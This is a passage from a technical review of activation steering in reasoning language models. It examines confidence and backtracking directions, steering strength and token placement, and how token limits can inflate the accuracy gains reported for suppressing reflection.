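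However, "confidence" is a stronger name than the method justifies. The method minimises entropy at the breaks between steps, where the model can open the next step with "Wait", "Alternatively" or a plain continuation. It can do this by making "Wait" and "Alternatively" less likely. The vectors also come from the last layer, so no later layer can turn them into a new decision. They directly change next-word probabilities, and any other effect comes through the text the model then writes.

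The changes in word use fit this explanation. After steering, steps began less often with "Wait" and more often with numbers and other words related to calculation. The experiment is good evidence that a vector chosen for low entropy can reduce both reflection and backtracking, but weak evidence that an internal sense of confidence controls them.

### How the two could be related

Suppose a model has an internal confidence level $c$, and its tendency to backtrack is

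$$b = -kc + e$$

where $k$ is positive and $e$ stands for everything else that influences backtracking. The confidence rating depends on $c$. Changing $c$ then changes both the rating and backtracking, while changing $e$ changes only backtracking. This is the one-way effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

If $e$ hardly varies, low confidence is the single cause of both stated doubt and changes of approach. If $e$ matters, backtracking has its own mechanism, which takes confidence as one input. The commitment direction supports the second account, because it controls backtracking without much effect on the rating and is nearly orthogonal to the confidence direction. Models' tendency to commit out of resignation, without high confidence, also supports it. But subtracting the commitment direction also promotes words like "However" and "But" fairly directly, so the direction may act close to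 the output. If it does, its success in controlling backtracking would be weak evidence about what leads the model to backtrack.

GPT-4o labelled some backtracking as uncertainty. This can't explain Cheng and colleagues' results, because they didn't use GPT-4o's behaviour labels. It could explain some of the similarity between the original vectors in the steering study, and a rough calculation shows how much.

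Suppose the true vectors for backtracking and uncertainty are equally long and at right angles. If a share $q$ of the segments with one label really belong to the other behaviour, the similarity becomes

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{(1-q)^2 + q^2}}$$

Backtracking made up about 4% of sentences in the distilled models and uncertainty about 9%. Ward and colleagues' figures suggest that GPT-4o misses about a fifth of the sentences that contain "wait". If it labelled all the missed sentences as uncertainty, they would make up about 9% of the sentences with that label, and the similarity between the two directions would be only about 0.1.

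The opposite mistake, labelling sentences that only express doubt as "backtracking", would distort the similarity more because backtracking is the smaller category. If GPT-4o mislabelled a number of sentences equal to a tenth of the uncertainty category in this way, they would make up over a fifth of the sentences labelled "backtracking", and the similarity would be about 0.28. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so labelling errors could account for a small or a large part of the moderate alignment.

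The steering evidence best fits two linked mechanisms, at least for confidence ratings and for backtracking after the model proposes an answer. It is not yet known whether this also holds for sentences like "Hmm, let's see" and for changes of approach in the middle of a calculation.

### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could remove the shared part of the original vectors and steer with what is left. If $u_B$ is the backtracking vector and $\hat u_U$ is the uncertainty vector scaled to length 1, the remainder is

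$$u_B^{\perp} = u_B - (u_B \cdot \hat u_U)\,\hat u_U$$

They would do the same with the roles reversed, and measure both behaviours in every steered trace. At a similarity of 0.5, the remainder keeps 87% of the original length. If it lost most of its effect on backtracking, the shared part would clearly matter more than its size suggests. The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | One shared cause | Two linked mechanisms | Overlap from labelling |
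|---|---|---|---|
| People correct the labels and researchers recompute the similarity | stays moderate | may fall or stay | falls sharply |
| Steer with the backtracking vector minus its uncertainty part | little effect on either behaviour | changes mainly backtracking | changes only backtracking |
| Steer with the uncertainty vector minus its backtracking part | little effect on either behaviour | changes uncertainty and, through it, backtracking | changes only uncertainty |

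Vennemeyer and colleagues ran this kind of steering test on false agreement, true agreement and flattery. Steering towards one behaviour had little effect on the others, and each vector still worked after they removed the other behaviours' directions from it. No published study appears to have run these tests on backtracking and uncertainty.

Removing a direction from the steering vector doesn't stop the model from using that direction later. A vector with no uncertainty component at layer 12 could still cause layer 15 to produce one. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) therefore distinguishes this test from a stricter one, which removes the shared direction from the model's activations at every layer and token. If the backtracking vector still increased backtracking under the stricter test, the effect would not depend on the uncertainty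 direction.

A cross-effect that remains after removal could also come from an association the model learned in training. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters with two unrelated habits, such as explaining science like a rubber duck and discouraging human friendships. Prompting or steering the models toward one habit could then bring out the other. R1's traces contain many expressions of doubt followed by a new approach, so distillation may have linked backtracking and uncertainty in a similar way.

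A hedged sentence makes backtracking more likely, so an uncertainty vector could increase backtracking just by making the model write hedged sentences. To rule this out, researchers could steer at a single token and measure the probability of a backtracking word before the model writes any new text.

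## Strength, placement, and the effect on length and accuracy

Researchers who have a vector and a layer must still decide how strongly to apply the vector and at which tokens. A vector that is too strong, or applied at too many tokens, can make a model produce broken text until it reaches its token limit. Venhoff and colleagues don't state the strength or the token positions they used in their paper.

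### Units of strength

The basic formula adds $\alpha r$ to the activation, so the size of the change depends on the length of $r$ as well as on $\alpha$. Researchers scale $r$ differently, and some use other formulas. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, made the change depend on the activation $h$ itself:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v\,(h \cdot v)$$

If $v$ has length 1, this multiplies the activation's component along $v$ by $1+\alpha$, so a strength of −1 is the same as ablation. Positive steering strengthens reflection only where the component is already positive, and pushes the activation further from reflection where the component is negative.

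| Study | Change to the activation | Tokens | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | add a multiple of the difference of means | first token of each step | −0.96 to +0.48 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | add a multiple of a vector of length 1 | paragraph boundaries | −100 |
| Cheng and colleagues | add a multiple of the difference of means | every token | 0.1 for whole traces |
| Zhu and colleagues | multiply the component along the vector | every token | best at 0.03 |
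| Zhang and colleagues | remove the component, then restore the original length | last token of each step | none to choose |

The strengths in the last column can't be compared directly because the vectors have different lengths, so a strength of −100 is not a hundred times as strong as −0.96. The method in the last row doesn't require choosing a strength, but it can only suppress a behaviour.

The rescaled vectors in the original study have the same norm as the mean activation, so adding one at full strength to every token would change the activations substantially. When Cheng and colleagues steered whole traces, they used a strength of 0.1 to avoid degenerate text.

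### Every token or one token per step

The usual method steers the activations at every token the model writes. Yan and colleagues argue that these changes accumulate. When the model computes the activation at token 500, attention brings in information from the 499 earlier tokens, which steering has already shifted, and steering then shifts the result again. Any odd wording also becomes context for later tokens. The activations can eventually end up far from any that occurred in training.

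Their alternative, stepwise steering, changes one token per step. If $z(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ and $d$ is the reflection direction, then

$$z'(t) = \begin{cases} z(t) + \lambda d & \text{if } t \text{ is the first token after a blank line} \\ z(t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Yan and colleagues compared every-token steering with stepwise steering on GSM8K, using the distilled Llama-8B. The model wrote about 40 steps per trace and 40 tokens per step, so stepwise steering changed only about one token in 40 directly. Accuracy fell sharply with every-token steering at strengths below −0.2 or above +0.3, but stayed close to the unsteered level with stepwise steering across the whole range they tried.

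At the same strength, though, stepwise steering applies much less steering in total than every-token steering, because it acts on only one token in 40. A strength of −0.96 then averages −0.024 per token, well inside the range where every-token steering did little harm. Comparing traces of the same length is fairer, and stepwise steering also gave more accurate answers in that comparison.

Which tokens researchers steer may matter as much as how many. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the highest usable strength for a Llama model was 80, whether steering covered all output tokens or only the last token of the prompt. The limit dropped to 3 when steering covered the whole prompt as well as the output. For a Gemma model, the corresponding limits were 50, 50 and 3. Steering every output token evidently had little cumulative effect in that experiment.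 Reasoning traces may behave differently, since they run to thousands of tokens and the model keeps using its earlier steps much as it uses a prompt.

SEAL used stepwise placement before ReflCtrl, adding its vector only at the blank lines between steps, according to *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026). Yan and colleagues' formula for ReflCtrl adds the vector one token later, although their overview of the method also places the change at the blank line. The difference matters because only steering at the blank line can affect whether the next step opens with "Wait".

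Researchers can also vary the strength over time. Cheng and colleagues added their confidence direction to every token, either from the start or after a delay of 5,000 tokens. Steering from the start shortened responses by 8% to 20% in three 32-billion-parameter models and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, averaged over five sets of questions. Delayed steering shortened responses by only 3% to 10%, but accuracy changed by −0.7 to +0.4 points. The researchers suspect that too much confidence does the most harm early on, when the model makes choices that shape the rest of the trace.

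*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes the opposite schedule, in which steering starts strong and fades as the text grows. This limits the disturbance that builds up, whereas delaying steering protects the model's early planning.

### What less and more reflection do to accuracy

Yan and colleagues tested stepwise steering with limits of 8,192 tokens on GSM8K and 16,384 on MATH-500. The table gives averages over ten runs, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

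| Model and test | Unsteered accuracy | Tokens at −0.96 | Accuracy at −0.96 | Tokens at +0.48 | Accuracy at +0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 90.09% | −48.5% | −1.75 | +124.2% | +0.16 |
| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 95.15% | −43.2% | −0.08 | +184.7% | −0.31 |
| Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 85.98% | −31.6% | −3.84 | +50.4% | +0.92 |
| Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 91.44% | −32.2% | −2.22 | +74.6% | +0.42 |

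Judging by the variation between runs, Qwen-14B's loss on GSM8K could be due to chance, but the other three losses are much too large. So the models can do without much of their reflection on easy word problems, but less of it on competition problems. The loss in accuracy also depends on the subject. On high-school computer science questions, the same negative steering lowered Llama-8B's accuracy by 7.7 points but hardly changed Qwen-14B's.

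Yan and colleagues also split the MATH-500 results for Llama-8B by difficulty. Steering lowered accuracy from 98.0% to 94.8% on the 399 questions that the unsteered model usually got right, but only from 12.5% to 12.3% on the 60 hardest. Reflection may therefore mostly catch slips on problems the model can already solve. But if they sorted the questions using the same unsteered runs that serve as the baseline, some questions counted as easy partly through luck, and accuracy on those would drop in any new run, steered or not. Accuracy on the hard questions would rise for the same reason, which could hide a real loss from steering. Using a second set of unsteered runs as the baseline would remove this bias.

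Negative steering also shortened text outside the reflection steps. In the distilled Qwen-1.5B, it cut the text in reflection steps from 775 to 113 tokens per response, and all other text from 1,141 to 636. Reflection shrank by a larger proportion, but about 43% of the removed tokens came from steps without a reflection keyword. Some of those steps may have continued a check that began earlier.

Positive steering made GSM8K responses more than twice as long in Llama-8B and almost three times as long in Qwen-14B, with no clear gain in accuracy. Qwen-14B already answered 95% of the questions correctly, so it had little room to improve. The added reflection also seems to consist largely of checks that don't change the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that 84% to 89% of unsteered traces from three larger models contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine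 times on average.

More reflection can still help a weaker model. Zhu and colleagues steered Qwen-1.5B toward more reflection, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 84.1% to 87.4% and its average response length from 4,755 to 9,458 tokens. When they instead lengthened responses to a similar degree by appending "wait", accuracy reached only 85.5%, so the extra length doesn't seem to explain the whole gain from steering. Steering Qwen-7B made responses two and a half times as long but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points.

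Steering strength may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Zhu and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best accuracy on a validation set, and found that accuracy peaked at a small positive strength and then declined. Yan and colleagues report only one positive strength, and did not test it on Qwen-1.5B.

### Accuracy gains under a token limit

In most of these tests, suppressing reflection left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. Zhuang and colleagues report an increase from 60.8% to 78.4% for Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500, using a vector built from stable positions. But they cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, and this model's unsteered responses average about 5,500 tokens when given room to finish.

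The table combines their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested the same model on the same problems with a much higher limit.

| Token limit | Unsteered | SEAL vector | Vector from stable positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 18.2% | 42.6% | 50.4% |
| 4,096 | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| 32,768 | 84.0% | 81.6% | not tested |

Without any steering, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens added 42.6 points, and raising it to 32,768 added another 23. At those three limits, SEAL scored 24.4 points higher, 12.6 points higher and 2.4 points lower than the unsteered model. The last difference is small enough to be chance on 500 problems. The unsteered score of 84.0% is close to the 84.1% that Zhu and colleagues measured and the 83.9% that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists as DeepSeek's own figure.

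A simple formula shows how finishing on time can look like better reasoning. Let $\tau$ be the share of responses that hit the limit, $a$ the accuracy of those that finish, and $b$ the accuracy of those that don't. The overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-\tau)\,a + \tau b$$

Suppose cut-off responses are always wrong and finished ones are right 87% of the time. If steering lowers the truncation rate from 30% to 10% and changes nothing else, accuracy rises from 60.9% to 78.3%. That almost exactly matches the gain Zhuang and colleagues report, but these truncation rates are made up, and they don't report the real ones.

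Their sweep of strengths also fits the explanation that, under a tight token limit, almost anything that shortens the response raises accuracy. With the limit at 1,024 tokens, accuracy kept rising up to a strength of −100, the strongest they tried, and fell when they steered towards reflection.

Average response length doesn't fully explain the differences in accuracy. Asking the model to reflect less produced responses averaging 1,116 words with 67.2% accuracy, while SEAL produced responses averaging 1,103 words with 73.4% accuracy. The two methods could still differ in how many responses were cut off, because sets of responses with similar average lengths can contain different numbers of very long ones.

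Zhuang and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which makes reasoning models more prone to repetition, so some of their unsteered responses may have been endless loops. Steering could break such loops, but ordinary sampling might too.

The evidence suggests that SEAL's entire gain depended on the token limit. Most of the gain from the stable positions probably did too, but confirming this would require a direct test. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends reporting the truncation rate with every score and raising the limit when many responses hit it. In its example, doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens cut truncation from 59.2% to 3.0% and raised accuracy from 51.55% to 92.04%.

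Researchers could test this with a single set of long traces by running the steered and unsteered models with a limit of 32,768 tokens, using random sampling, and noting where in each response the final answer appears. Since the limit has no effect on the tokens before it, they could calculate the accuracy for every shorter limit from the same traces. Steering only helped the model finish if the two accuracy curves meet as the limit rises, but it improved the answers if a gap remains.

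A limit of 32,768 tokens is probably high enough. In experiments based on Qwen-1.5B, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) doubled a limit of about this size and found similar truncation rates. Zhang and colleagues found mostly repetition in the few failures that reached their limit.

With a token limit that high, suppressing reflection mainly saves tokens. Zhang and colleagues' own method shortened Qwen-1.5B's responses on MATH-500 by 25% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points, while Zhu and colleagues' method shortened them by 22% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The gains under tight limits are still useful to someone who can only use 4,096 tokens per answer.

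### Models that DeepSeek did not distil

Venhoff and colleagues left open whether their findings extend to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, such as QwQ. Yan and colleagues steered QwQ-32B with a reflection direction computed from its own traces. At a strength of −0.96, the model used 32.4% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 20.9% fewer on MATH-500. Accuracy fell by 0.14 and 0.34 points, which could be chance. Positive steering made its responses 51.6% and 32.8% longer and left accuracy unchanged.

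Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen 3 32B and Olmo 3 32B, both trained partly with reinforcement learning. They steered the models from an intermediate answer proposal onwards. Adding the confidence direction reduced the number of further proposals by 2.0 in Qwen 3 and 6.2 in Olmo 3, while subtracting it increased the number by 4.9 and 6.0, respectively.

| Model | Behaviours tested |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | reflection, which combines doubt, checking and changes of approach |
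| Qwen 3 32B, Olmo 3 32B | backtracking after an answer proposal; confidence ratings |

The method therefore carries over for reflection, backtracking after a proposed answer, and stated confidence. There appears to be no comparable test for example testing, adding knowledge, or changing approach mid-calculation. Developers usually fine-tune such models on written reasoning before reinforcement learning, so these models are not pure examples of reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero would be a cleaner test.

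The researchers also computed new directions for each of these models, so their results show that each model has such directions but do not show whether one from an R1-distilled model would work in it. Zhuang and colleagues reused a vector from Qwen-1.5B in DeepScaleR-1.5B, where it raised accuracy from 72.6% to 81.2% under the 4,096-token limit. But DeepScaleR is Qwen-1.5B with additional reinforcement learning, so it started with whatever Qwen-1.5B had learned from distillation. Its published score without steering is 87.8%, which suggests that the limit inflated this gain too.

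### Signs that steering has gone wrong

- The model repeats itself or its text breaks down. Cheng and colleagues found that responses under strong steering typically ran to the limit without giving an answer. Switching from greedy decoding to random sampling did not reliably prevent degenerate text in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), so it is safer to reduce the strength or steer fewer tokens.
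- More responses hit the token limit than without steering. Their low accuracy then says little about the quality of the reasoning, and counts of behaviours cover only the beginning of each trace.
- Keywords become more common, but the model doesn't change its approach. If it writes "Wait" and then repeats the same calculation, steering has added a word or a recheck, not backtracking. Reading the paragraph after each added "Wait" is the simplest way to find out.
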